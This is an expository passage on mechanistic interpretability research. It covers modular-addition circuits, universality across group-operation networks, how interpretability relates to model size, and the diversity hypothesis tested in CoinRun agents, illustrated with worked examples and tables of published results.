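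| Steps from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logit for k = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Logit for k = 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The lead over the next-highest answer grows from 0.13 to 1. Either frequency alone would work equally well for this task, since k = 5 only rearranges the same twelve points on the circle.

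*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies, published between 2022 and 2025, that found the circle in networks trained on modular addition. If a feature is a direction that tracks cos wa or sin wa, this is much better evidence that different networks learn the same type of feature than anyone has for image models.

### The clock and the pizza

Adding angles this way requires multiplying coordinates. A transformer can multiply through attention, but a layer of ReLU neurons can't do so directly. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with n = 59 and concluded that the networks learned two different algorithms. Those with ordinary attention tended to use the procedure above, which the researchers call the clock. When the researchers fixed the attention to weight both inputs equally, the network used a procedure they call the pizza.

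The pizza algorithm averages the two points. For 8 and 6 on the 12-hour circle, the average is (−0.75, −0.43), which is inside the circle at an angle of 210°. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it is on the circle at 30°. These angles are opposite ends of one line through the centre, and every pair with the sum 2 has its average somewhere on that line. The network only has to find out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the average falls in. This takes an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The logit becomes

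|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the average from the centre, and the second is the clock's logit. For 8 and 6 the first factor is 0.87. For the opposite numbers 4 and 10 it is 0, so every answer gets a logit of 0. The same happens for 3 and 9, although the right answer for that pair is different. With n = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones still cause errors. Additional circles help because a pair nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

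They also compared both formulas with the pizza network's logits, one circle at a time. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the clock formula for about 75%. In the network with ordinary attention, by contrast, the logit of the right answer hardly depended on a − b. Changing a network's width or attention strength could switch it abruptly from one type of behaviour to the other. The two types of network had the same training data and circular features but seemed to have different circuits, which became a well-known counterexample to universality.

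### One algorithm or two?

The counterexample now looks weaker. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the sums that the neurons pass to ReLU. In both, these sums have approximately the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

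where φ is a shift that differs between neurons. The right-hand side depends on a and b only through the two sums in brackets, which are the coordinates of the pizza's average, doubled. If the formula holds, all the neurons with a given frequency therefore need only two numbers between them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that two directions did account for over 99% of the variation, in the clock network as well as in the pizza network.

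They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs excited each neuron most. The results for ordinary and fixed attention were almost indistinguishable. Neurons in both responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing sign of the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. Zhong and colleagues measured real differences in the outputs, but these seem to be variations within one method.

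A network that kept the two inputs side by side instead of adding them was clearly different. Its neurons had unrelated shifts for a and b, so each frequency needed four numbers: the cosine and sine of both angles. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count it as related to the others, because adding the two cosines together and the two sines together gives the pizza network's coordinates. This match is looser than the one between the clock and pizza networks.

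The match becomes looser still in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, where McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare all these networks to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, remainders for divisors with no common factor identify a number. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 satisfies both. In a network, each frequency acts approximately like a divisor. In the table above, k = 1 gives high logits to answers one step away and k = 5 to those five steps away, and only the right answer scores close to 1 on both.

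This account makes testable predictions. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of frequencies proportional to log n is enough for a clear lead, and the number their networks learned grew at roughly this rate as n increased. They also replaced the sums in the neurons with fitted waves and found that networks with one to four hidden layers usually kept their accuracy.

These networks share an algorithm only when it is described at a level that ignores how the weights carry it out. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare the algorithm to a search procedure that two programmers write with different data structures. For their circuits to match in the sense of "Zoom In", the networks would need the same features with the same weights between them. A more abstract description fits more networks but is less useful to someone who wants to read the weights of a new network.

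### Why two copies learn different frequencies

Even two networks of the same design can use different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the random starting weights. At first, each neuron contains a little of every frequency. During training, the frequency that starts out larger and better aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights grows faster than the rest. By the end, each neuron has a single frequency.

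The competition takes place separately in each neuron, so a wide network can end up with every frequency. With n = 23 there are 11 distinct frequencies, and the 512 neurons in He and colleagues' network covered all of them. Retraining such a network changes which neuron has which frequency but not which features the network has. McCracken and colleagues found that depth and input representation also matter. Networks with one hidden layer and a fixed input for each number learned about n/2 frequencies, which is all of them. Adding another layer, or letting the network learn how to represent its inputs, reduced this to a handful, and they don't know why. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), changing the learning rule spread a network's dependence over more frequencies. So whether two small networks have matching features can depend on design and training details unrelated to the task.

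### Combining rearrangements

Modular addition is an operation on one kind of mathematical group. Another group is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Here the network is given two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one and then the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used such tasks to test universality directly in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They distinguish a strong form, in which similarly trained networks all learn the same features and circuits, from a weak form, in which the networks' solutions share common principles but the way each network implements them is somewhat arbitrary.

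The common principle they propose uses representations in the mathematical sense, which assign a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, with one representation for each frequency. The simplest useful representation of S5 is the sign, a single number that is 1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Multiplying the signs of two rearrangements gives the sign of their combination, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible answers. For example, two odd rearrangements combine into an even one, since −1 × −1 = 1. The "standard" representation assigns a different 4 by 4 matrix to each of the 120 rearrangements, so it can identify the exact answer.

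According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for both inputs, multiplies them with its ReLU neurons, and gives the highest logit to the answer whose matrix matches the product. Their main S5 network used the sign and standard representations. Removing the product of the standard matrices from its hidden layer raised its loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the same general method for seven groups: two of modular addition, two of the symmetries of polygons and three of rearrangements. Both plain networks and transformers learned it, with four training runs for each. But when the researchers trained 50 networks on S5, the group of rearrangements of five objects, the networks varied in which representations they learned and how many. The sign and standard representations were the most common, and no network learned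 the one with 6 by 6 matrices. The researchers take this as evidence for weak universality and against the strong form.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) soon called the method itself into question. It examined networks trained on S5 and on S6, the rearrangements of six objects, and proposed instead that neurons test whether the answer belongs to a particular set, such as all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place. Two teams had thus found different algorithms in the same kind of network trained on the same task. Judging whether two circuits match requires a correct description of each.

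Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both teams had seen part of one structure. In their account, the matrices of a representation permute a small set of vectors, and a complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors. This also explains why networks learn one of the two 4 by 4 matrix representations of S5, the standard one, far more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The standard one needs 5 vectors and 25 neurons, whereas the other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons. What a particular network learns is a matter of chance, but circuits that need fewer neurons are more likely.

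Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. They could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S5. Most of the others received no useful guarantee, and many of those departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. The account based on sets alone gave no useful guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues also repeated the ablation-style experiments meant to support that account on a network for which it could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it. So there is good evidence that about half the networks have matching circuits, apart from which representations they use. No one has shown a match for the rest, even though they had the same design and task.

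### Across tasks and sizes

The group networks give the clearest evidence of matches across tasks, though they mostly share a method rather than specific features. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that neurons also settle on single frequencies, with aligned shifts, when the task is a generalised form of modular addition. A frequency for n = 113 is still a different feature from one for n = 59. Smaller patterns may carry over to less related tasks. For the sign, Wu and colleagues describe a circuit of two neurons that compute ReLU(L − R) and ReLU(R − L), where L and R are the signs of the two inputs. The simplified dog-head circuit used the same two terms, but it leaves out most of the real circuit, so the match is at best a shared motif.

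Matches across sizes are harder to find. The networks in the comparisons of modular addition had at most four hidden layers and did only that task. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Feucht and colleagues of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. To find the month six months after August, the model has to work out that 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. A small network trained only on addition modulo 12 would learn circles for n = 12. Llama instead uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for months, days of the week, hours and ordinary sums. This circuit is shared between tasks within one large network, and a network with a single task has no such reason to share one.

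## Model size: why a one-hidden-layer digit classifier can be harder to read than InceptionV1

A small network can be harder to read than a large one, even though it has far fewer weights. Reading a network here means saying in words what its weights and neurons respond to. In a small classifier, it is easy to calculate how much each neuron adds to each digit's score, but this explains little if nobody can say what the neuron detects. A digit classifier with no hidden layer avoids this problem because each weight connects one pixel to one digit.

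### Templates

Take images of 3 by 3 pixels, with 1 for ink and 0 for background, and a classifier that distinguishes 0s from 1s with these weights:

```
weights for "0"     weights for "1"
  1   0   1           -1   1  -1
  1  -2   1           -1   2  -1
  1   0   1           -1   1  -1
```

A 0 has ink in every pixel except the centre. Multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding up the products gives 6 for "0" and −4 for "1". A 1 has ink only in the middle column and gets −2 for "0" and 4 for "1". If a speck of ink falls in the centre of the 0, its scores change to 4 and −2, and the centre pixel's two weights are clearly the cause.

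The weights for a digit act as a template that the classifier compares with the image. ml4a's *Looking inside neural nets*, an online tutorial, shows that templates learned from MNIST look like blurry digits. The template for 0 is dark in the middle because the other digits usually have ink there. But a template is only meaningful relative to the others. Adding 5 to the top-left weight in both grids above would raise both scores equally whenever that pixel has ink, so the classifier's answers would stay the same.

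Clear templates also depend on the training images. The tutorial trains the same kind of classifier on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, and it labels only about 37% of them correctly. Its templates are mostly vague patches of colour, such as blue around the edges for airplanes and ships. The arithmetic is as simple as before, but a single template can't match cats facing different directions.

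### What a hidden layer changes

When ml4a adds a hidden layer of ten neurons to the digit classifier, the clear templates disappear. Some of the neurons' weights look like distorted digits, and others look like half loops, diagonal lines or holes. Each digit's score is now a weighted sum of the ten neurons' outputs. The score for 0, for example, comes mostly from neurons with high weights around the outer rim.

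A slightly larger network is harder to describe. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, a lesson from a series of animated mathematics videos, examines a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. It has 13,002 weights and biases and classifies about 96% of new digits correctly. The series had introduced this design in the hope that the first hidden layer would detect short edges and the second would combine them into loops and lines, but the first-layer weights look "almost random", with only some loose patterns. The network also confidently classifies an image of random noise as a 5, because its training never rewarded uncertainty.

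Some messy weights have simple causes. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a page in the documentation for the software library scikit-learn, notes that weights without structure may belong to neurons that the network doesn't use. Very large weights may mean that the learning rate was too high or that training didn't penalize large weights enough.

A deeper reason applies even to a well-trained network. With one hidden layer, the score for digit c is

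s_c = a_c + Σ_j v_cj ReLU(w_j · x + b_j)

where x is the image, w_j and b_j are the weights and bias of hidden neuron j, v_cj is that neuron's weight to digit c, and a_c is the digit's own bias. For any particular image, the silent neurons contribute nothing and ReLU leaves the others unchanged. The pixels therefore still have a template,

T_c = Σ v_cj w_j, summed over the neurons that fire,

but the template changes whenever a different set of neurons fires. Ten hidden neurons allow up to 1,024 such sets, and 300 allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

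Suppose the image has three pixels and two hidden neurons, A and B, have weights (3, −1, 2) and (3, −2, 2) and no biases. The score is A − B.

| Image | A | B | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (1, 1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

When both neurons fire, the template is (3, −1, 2) − (3, −2, 2) = (0, 1, 0), so the score equals the brightness of the middle pixel, although neither neuron seems to detect that pixel. Someone who describes A and B separately will miss this. Subtracting the weights reveals it, but gives the wrong score for the third image, 1 instead of 0, because neither neuron fires there. In the fourth image only A fires, so making the middle pixel brighter lowers the score.

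InceptionV1 applies ReLU after every convolution, so it has the same complication many times over. Researchers could still read parts of it because many of its neurons, such as the curve detectors, made sense individually. We still need to explain why so few neurons in a small digit classifier make sense on their own.

### Olah's curve

One answer comes from *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), which predates "Zoom In". It describes a graph that Olah used to show how interpretability might change as models become stronger. The post came out of long discussions with Olah, but Hubinger presents it as an interpretation of Olah's views.

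The curve starts high, because anyone can read the coefficients of a simple model such as linear regression, and then falls. Olah theorized that middling models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused concepts that only roughly track the real ones. Stronger models can express the proper concepts and so become clearer. As an example, Olah said that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet. Olah expected this improvement to continue until around human-level performance. Beyond that, concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien, and the curve would fall again. Hubinger suspected that this last fall reflects the limits of an unaided person, and that someone with enough help from AI might still understand such models.

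Olah later gave a more detailed ranking in a reply to *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, an online post named after the dip in the curve:

| Model | Olah's impression |
|---|---|
| Digit classifier with no hidden layer | Easy to understand |
| Digit classifier with one hidden layer | Very hard to understand |
| Large convolutional networks for MNIST or CIFAR | Perhaps slightly easier, with some clear filters |
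| AlexNet | Noticeably more interpretable, with quite a few clear neurons |
| InceptionV1 | More interpretable still |

Olah describes these observations as qualitative, "not rigorous" and "not systematic". The graph dates from a talk in about 2017, and he asks people not to take it too seriously.

Even if every impression in the ranking is right, the ranking can't show that size is the cause, because the networks also differ in depth, convolution and training images. Only the last step, from AlexNet to InceptionV1, keeps the training task the same, and InceptionV1 is more readable despite having fewer parameters (6.8 million, compared with about 60 million for AlexNet). InceptionV1 is also more accurate, so the ranking fits the curve only if "stronger" means something like better performance.

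### Five explanations and how to separate them

In the same reply, Olah lists several possible reasons for the pattern and suspects that the truth is a mixture of them. The first is the original theory that a weak model, with its limited capacity, uses a collection of poor rules of thumb, which can be far more complicated than the right concept. The second is overfitting. ImageNet is harder than MNIST and networks overfit it less severely, so the clearer neurons might be due to the data. A third is superposition. The later models in the ranking may, for some reason, store fewer features in shared neurons, which would make those neurons easier to label.

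These three explanations make different predictions about a digit classifier with one hidden layer:

| Change | If capacity is the cause | If overfitting is the cause | If superposition is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on an endless supply of new digits | Neurons stay unclear | Neurons become clearer | Neurons stay unclear |
| Add many hidden neurons | Neurons become clearer | Neurons become no clearer | Neurons become clearer if features stop sharing them |
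| Describe directions instead of neurons | Directions are unclear too | Directions are unclear too | Directions are clear |

The first experiment is practical because a program can generate new digits by slanting, stretching and thickening existing ones. Adding neurons is less informative, since both limited capacity and superposition predict an improvement. Adding them can also fail to help, because the missing capacity might be depth or convolution rather than width, and the formula networks described earlier shared neurons even when they had more than enough.

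To test limited capacity more directly, a researcher could write a one-hidden-layer classifier by hand, with neurons for bars, loops and diagonal strokes, and use it to label an endless supply of images. A second network of the same size would then learn from those labels. It has the capacity for a clear solution, because the first network is one, and it can't overfit if it never sees the same image twice. If its neurons are still unclear, then neurons can be unreadable without limited capacity or overfitting.

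Barez and colleagues point out that methods such as sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even when there is no superposition, so finding such features doesn't prove superposition. Neurons A and B above show how this could happen. The clear feature was their difference, but they weren't storing more features than there were neurons. To show superposition, the researcher would have to find more features than neurons and confirm that the network uses them.

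Olah's fourth explanation is that these causes interact. A feature that comes from overfitting detects a very specific case, perhaps a single unusual 4, so it is rarely active. Rare features are well suited to superposition, as the pentagon network showed. Overfitting could therefore make neurons unreadable even if each memorised feature is intelligible by itself. If so, directions in an overfitted classifier should stand for particular training images, whereas under the simple overfitting explanation they should make no sense at all. More training data should also reduce the overlap between features. Limited capacity could interact with superposition in a similar way, if a weak model's odd heuristics are also rarely active.

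The last possibility is that the pattern is peculiar to vision, or to the models Olah studied. If so, networks for other kinds of input should show no dip in interpretability. One could test this without changing the task by giving a small network a list of the strokes in each digit instead of its pixels. If the neurons became easy to interpret with the same digits, labels and number of neurons, the difficulty would lie in getting from pixels to strokes. The comparison would have to allow for a list of strokes also making the task easier.

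### Tiny transformers

The best-known evidence that the dip in interpretability is peculiar to vision models comes from Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the work on modular addition and rearrangements. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* reproduces an exchange in which Nanda doubts that the dip exists in language models, because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. Nanda says that tiny image models turned out to be really hard to interpret and tiny transformers fairly easy.

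The post's author was not convinced that this contradicts the curve. One-layer transformers might belong with linear regression on the readable left-hand side, with today's large language models still in the dip. But this makes the curve hard to refute, since someone can place any readable model outside the dip and any unreadable one inside it. To avoid this, one would have to measure strength independently and say in advance where the dip should be. A commenter suggested saving the curve another way, by making the vertical axis measure the total amount of a model's ability that people can explain. A tiny transformer would then score low because it does very little, even though people understand nearly all of what it does.

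Another commenter had found a tiny network for modular addition "very clean and interpretable" and guessed that discrete inputs favour clean, logical algorithms. Such a network receives the number 8 directly, but a pixel is only a shade of grey, so an image network must devote many of its parameters to turning pixels into anything meaningful. The commenter thought this extra work might cause the confusion, but admitted they could be reading too much into a few cases.

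The formula networks in the section on superposition took only true-or-false inputs. Researchers could read the formula from the weights even though single neurons were ambiguous. Discrete inputs may therefore make the overall algorithm easier to find without making individual neurons clear.

Image networks and transformers differ in more than their input. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, Nanda notes that InceptionV1 has no attention or residual stream and classifies images instead of generating anything. Superposition may also affect the two differently. Olah believes it is the main obstacle to understanding language models, whose features seem to be much sparser than those of vision models. If that is right, small language models and small image models could be hard or easy to read for unrelated reasons.

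### Measuring interpretability in larger models

The stronger half of the curve is easier to test because many large image models are publicly available. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked people to interpret neurons from nine of them. The smallest was InceptionV1 and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million parameters. The training sets ranged from about a million ImageNet photographs to 400 million images from the web.

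In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that strongly excited a neuron and one that did the opposite, along with nine reference images that excited the neuron and nine that did not. The participant had to match each photograph to the right set, and guessing would be right half the time. The researchers tested 767 neurons in total, choosing 84 at random from most of the models, and had 30 people judge each neuron. They kept 76,000 responses that passed their quality checks.

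Participants scored around 80% for every model when the reference images were photographs. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models were not easier to interpret. Participants scored slightly lower on two of the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on InceptionV1. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. Scores were lower when the reference images were feature visualisations, and they tended to fall as the models' accuracy rose.

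A score of 80% overstates how well people understood the neurons, because the test used the photographs that gave each neuron its most extreme values in the whole dataset. A harder version for two models used photographs from the 99th percentile of each neuron's values. Performance dropped sharply, and with feature visualisations it fell almost to chance. People apparently knew what excited a neuron most but much less about how it usually behaved.

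These results are evidence against the claim that models keep getting clearer as they get stronger. They don't show whether the dip exists, because the study included neither AlexNet nor a digit classifier, and InceptionV1 was among the smallest models it tested. The study also tested neurons one at a time, so a model with clear features spread over many neurons would score badly.

Another weakness of the task is that participants can choose correctly by elimination, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They may see that a neuron has nothing to do with corn, for example, without knowing what it does detect. To measure this, the researchers replaced the most exciting reference images with ones from the middle of the neuron's range, which give almost no information about it. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for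 ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Subtracting the new scores as baselines leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for the transformer, which reverses their order. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, although this correction alone doesn't show a clear benefit from size.

### Newer tests

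*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look to people. The program compares each photograph with the reference images and estimates the probability of a correct match. Its scores for individual neurons had a correlation of 0.80 with those of human participants. The researchers also used the program to pick the easiest and hardest neurons in two networks, and new participants found them easy and hard as predicted.

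They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 image models, and InceptionV1 ranked first. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate models tended to score lower (a correlation of roughly −0.5). Much of the difference came from a minority of neurons that were nearly impossible to interpret. Because the program imitates the same matching task, its scores may have the same problem with elimination.

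Two of the results are relevant to Olah's explanations. Wider layers tended to be more interpretable, as expected if extra neurons reduce superposition, but width is also related to other factors, such as a layer's depth. In a ResNet-50 the researchers trained themselves, the average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined even as accuracy rose. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. That would be the opposite of confused concepts giving way to clear ones, at least within a single training run.

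Colin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers so that they could judge the models by the resulting features instead of by neurons. Participants saw examples of what activated a feature, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new photograph. A click scored 50 for an average position in the image and 100 for the best possible one. In a separate test, participants described features in words, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions fitted the images and agreed with each other.

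| Model | Training | Score for location |
|---|---|---:|
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 |

ViT-B is a larger version of ViT-S, so the first two rows come closest to comparing size alone. The larger model did better on location, and people agreed more about what its features were, but their descriptions fitted the images no better. The last four models are general-purpose models about the size of ViT-B. All four were less interpretable than ViT-B and better at classifying ImageNet photographs. Across the six models, interpretability did not correlate significantly with accuracy, though six models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Interpretability was much more closely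 related to how far a feature's response was confined to a small part of the image.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the general-purpose models may have developed "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. Such features would resemble the alien concepts at the far end of Olah's curve. A simpler possibility is that these models' features respond to larger and less distinct areas, which makes them harder for people to interpret. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was clearly easier to interpret than DINOv2.

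Size does seem to help in some language models designed to be readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which most weights are zero. Enlarging such a model without adding nonzero weights made it more capable and easier to interpret, as judged by the size of its circuits. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), all four measures of interpretability improved as training compute rose a thousandfold. Both designs control how the model may use its extra capacity, which ordinary training does not.

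None of these studies compares digit classifiers of different sizes, so Olah's impressions remain the main evidence for the dip in interpretability. The matching task would be a poor way to make that comparison, because participants could match one 7 to others without knowing which part of the digit excites the neuron. It would be better to ask them to click on that part.

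## Training data: diversity, overfitting and memorised examples

In Olah's ranking of models, the hardest network to read was trained on handwritten digits and the easiest on ImageNet photographs. The training images might therefore explain the difference better than the number of neurons does. In 2020 Jacob Hilton and colleagues, guided by Olah, proposed the diversity hypothesis, a general rule linking readable features to varied training data. They had trained networks to play a video game and found readable features only in those trained on many different levels.

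### The hypothesis and its two directions

According to the hypothesis, a network usually forms features that people can interpret "if and only if" its training data are varied enough, and this applies separately to each level of abstraction. In a photograph, edges and colours are low-level, objects are higher, and relations between objects are higher still. Data can vary a lot at one level and little at another. For example, a million pictures of the same three shapes in different places vary in layout but hardly at all in shape.

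"Only if" means that readable features don't form without diversity. When a network sees few distinct examples, it can get them right by using accidental details, and training doesn't favour features that would also work on new examples. Hilton and colleagues expect people to recognise only features that are fairly general. "If" means that diversity is usually enough. They allow exceptions to this direction, because training doesn't favour a feature that the task doesn't require, however much that feature varies in the data.

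An interpretable feature learned from monotonous data would count against "only if", and an uninterpretable network trained on varied data would count against "if". However, "only if" may be true by definition. If raters call a feature interpretable only when it responds to the same thing in many situations, they will reject any feature tied to one training example, even if someone can say exactly which example it detects.

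### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a player runs and jumps towards a coin while avoiding saws, enemies and lava. A program generates every level, randomising the layout but using a small stock of pictures for the objects. The network receives an image of 64 by 64 pixels and outputs a probability for each action, along with a "value", roughly the estimated chance of reaching the coin. It has five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. The listed layer sizes give a total of about 360,000 weights and biases, only one and a half times as many as in the digit classifier with 300 hidden neurons. After about two billion steps of training, the network failed roughly one level in 200.

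To find features, Hilton and colleagues estimated how much each channel raised or lowered the value. To estimate this, they multiplied the channel's response by the average rate at which the value changed with that response as the whole layer was scaled up from zero. They then reduced these estimates to a few recurring patterns. In the third convolutional layer, the patterns corresponded to coins, saws, enemies moving left and other objects.

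The other layers were much harder to read than the third, which deals with where objects are. The level generator randomises those positions. At a lower level, the game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the early features seemed to be mostly memorised arrangements of colour. At a higher level, it has a few simple rules, and the late features were mixtures of objects that nobody could decipher. This fits the hypothesis well, although the layers differ in more than the diversity of what they deal with. The network's design also mattered, since a version with 12 convolutional layers had object features spread over several layers and mixed with less readable ones.

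To test this more directly, the team trained networks on different numbers of levels, two networks for each number. Two researchers then rated eight features per network on whether each consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. A background object, for example, should have no effect. The table shows averages over the two networks and, for the ratings, also over the two researchers.

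| Training levels | Success on unseen levels (%) | Features rated interpretable (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so the networks in the upper rows were badly overfitted. Both columns rise overall, but between 100 and 1,000 training levels the networks got better at unseen levels while their features became no easier to interpret. Networks trained on 3,000 levels completed nine in ten unseen levels, yet raters could interpret only about a third of their features. A network can apparently generalise fairly well before most of its features become clear to people.

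The ratings were subjective. One researcher rated 52.5% of one 100-level network's features interpretable, and the other rated 8.75%. Without the higher rating, the average for 100 levels would be 9% and the dip at 300 would disappear. Hilton and colleagues also say the raters were not completely blind. A network that has memorised its levels can predict how many steps remain, so its value estimate rises smoothly, and a rater could guess the number of levels from that. The researchers stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which may have biased the selection. They call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The difference between the top and bottom rows is probably too large for these flaws to explain, but the exact shape of the curve is not reliable.

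### Blinding the agent to one hazard

A rating shows what a feature seems to detect, not whether the network uses it. To test use, Hilton and colleagues edited the fully trained network so that it could no longer read a chosen feature. If v is the feature's direction and h the layer's values, the edit replaces h with

h − (v·h / v·v) v

With v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10), the value along v is 11. Subtracting 11v from h leaves (−1.6, 1.2), whose value along v is 0. The team built this subtraction into the weights of the next layer. Because the directions were close to single channels, the edit was nearly the same as deleting one channel's outgoing weights. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by cause.

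| Network | Saws (%) | Enemies moving left (%) | Enemies moving right (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Blinded to saws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

Each edit mainly increased failures from the hazard it targeted, which is good evidence that the network uses these features as their labels suggest. The rise in the last column was smaller, perhaps because enemies can turn round. But the network must also have another way to detect saws. When the team made the saws invisible, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them, far more than the blinded network did with visible saws.

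### Where variety was not enough

Feature visualisation had worked well on InceptionV1, but on this network it produced only featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer. Hilton and colleagues varied the method in several ways without success. They also tried to diversify the training images, by retraining the network on randomly generated pictures of the objects and by adding noise, but this made no noticeable difference.

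Their explanation is that CoinRun requires little visual ability. The network can detect an object from a small configuration of pixels. This shortcut works in the game but gives unpredictable results on the strange images encountered during visualisation. In one level, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background was next to a wall, and the value jumped from 95% to 98%, as if the shape were a coin. The team suggests that diversity may have to be judged relative to what the task requires. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute unless someone specifies those requirements before looking at the features.

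Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, describes a similar case from the same game, CoinRun, using networks that predicted the reward for each move rather than playing. They had a low error on test data, but they didn't adequately represent the relevant features and made bad predictions outside the usual distribution. Interpretability tools did not clearly show what the networks were computing instead. Optimising the image of a real scene with a high predicted reward raised the prediction to 1,401 after 128 steps and turned nearly the whole image into random-looking pixels. A varied game and good test results therefore don't guarantee readable features.

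Training on a larger collection of photographs didn't make neurons easier to interpret either. In the human tests described in the previous section, Zimmermann and colleagues compared two versions each of ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B, one trained on ImageNet and one on the much larger collection of web images. The result is only limited evidence against "if", because ImageNet may already be diverse enough. In CoinRun, too, going from 30,000 to 100,000 levels brought no improvement. The comparison also changed more than the images, since the versions trained on web images learned from captions instead of class labels.

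### Training examples stored as features

The diversity hypothesis links unreadable features to overfitting but doesn't explain what an overfitted network computes. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied this question using the toy model that stores five features as a pentagon in two neurons. They trained it repeatedly on a fixed set of T examples, whereas earlier experiments had used an endless supply of new ones.

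Each example has 10,000 features. A feature is 0 with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so about ten are active in each example. The researchers scaled every example x to length 1. As before, the model compresses x into h = Wx and is trained to reconstruct x from h.

When T is small, the model represents each training example as if it were a feature. The columns of W, which are the directions of the features, show no clear pattern, but in a model with two hidden neurons, the hidden values of the training examples form a regular polygon with one corner for each example.

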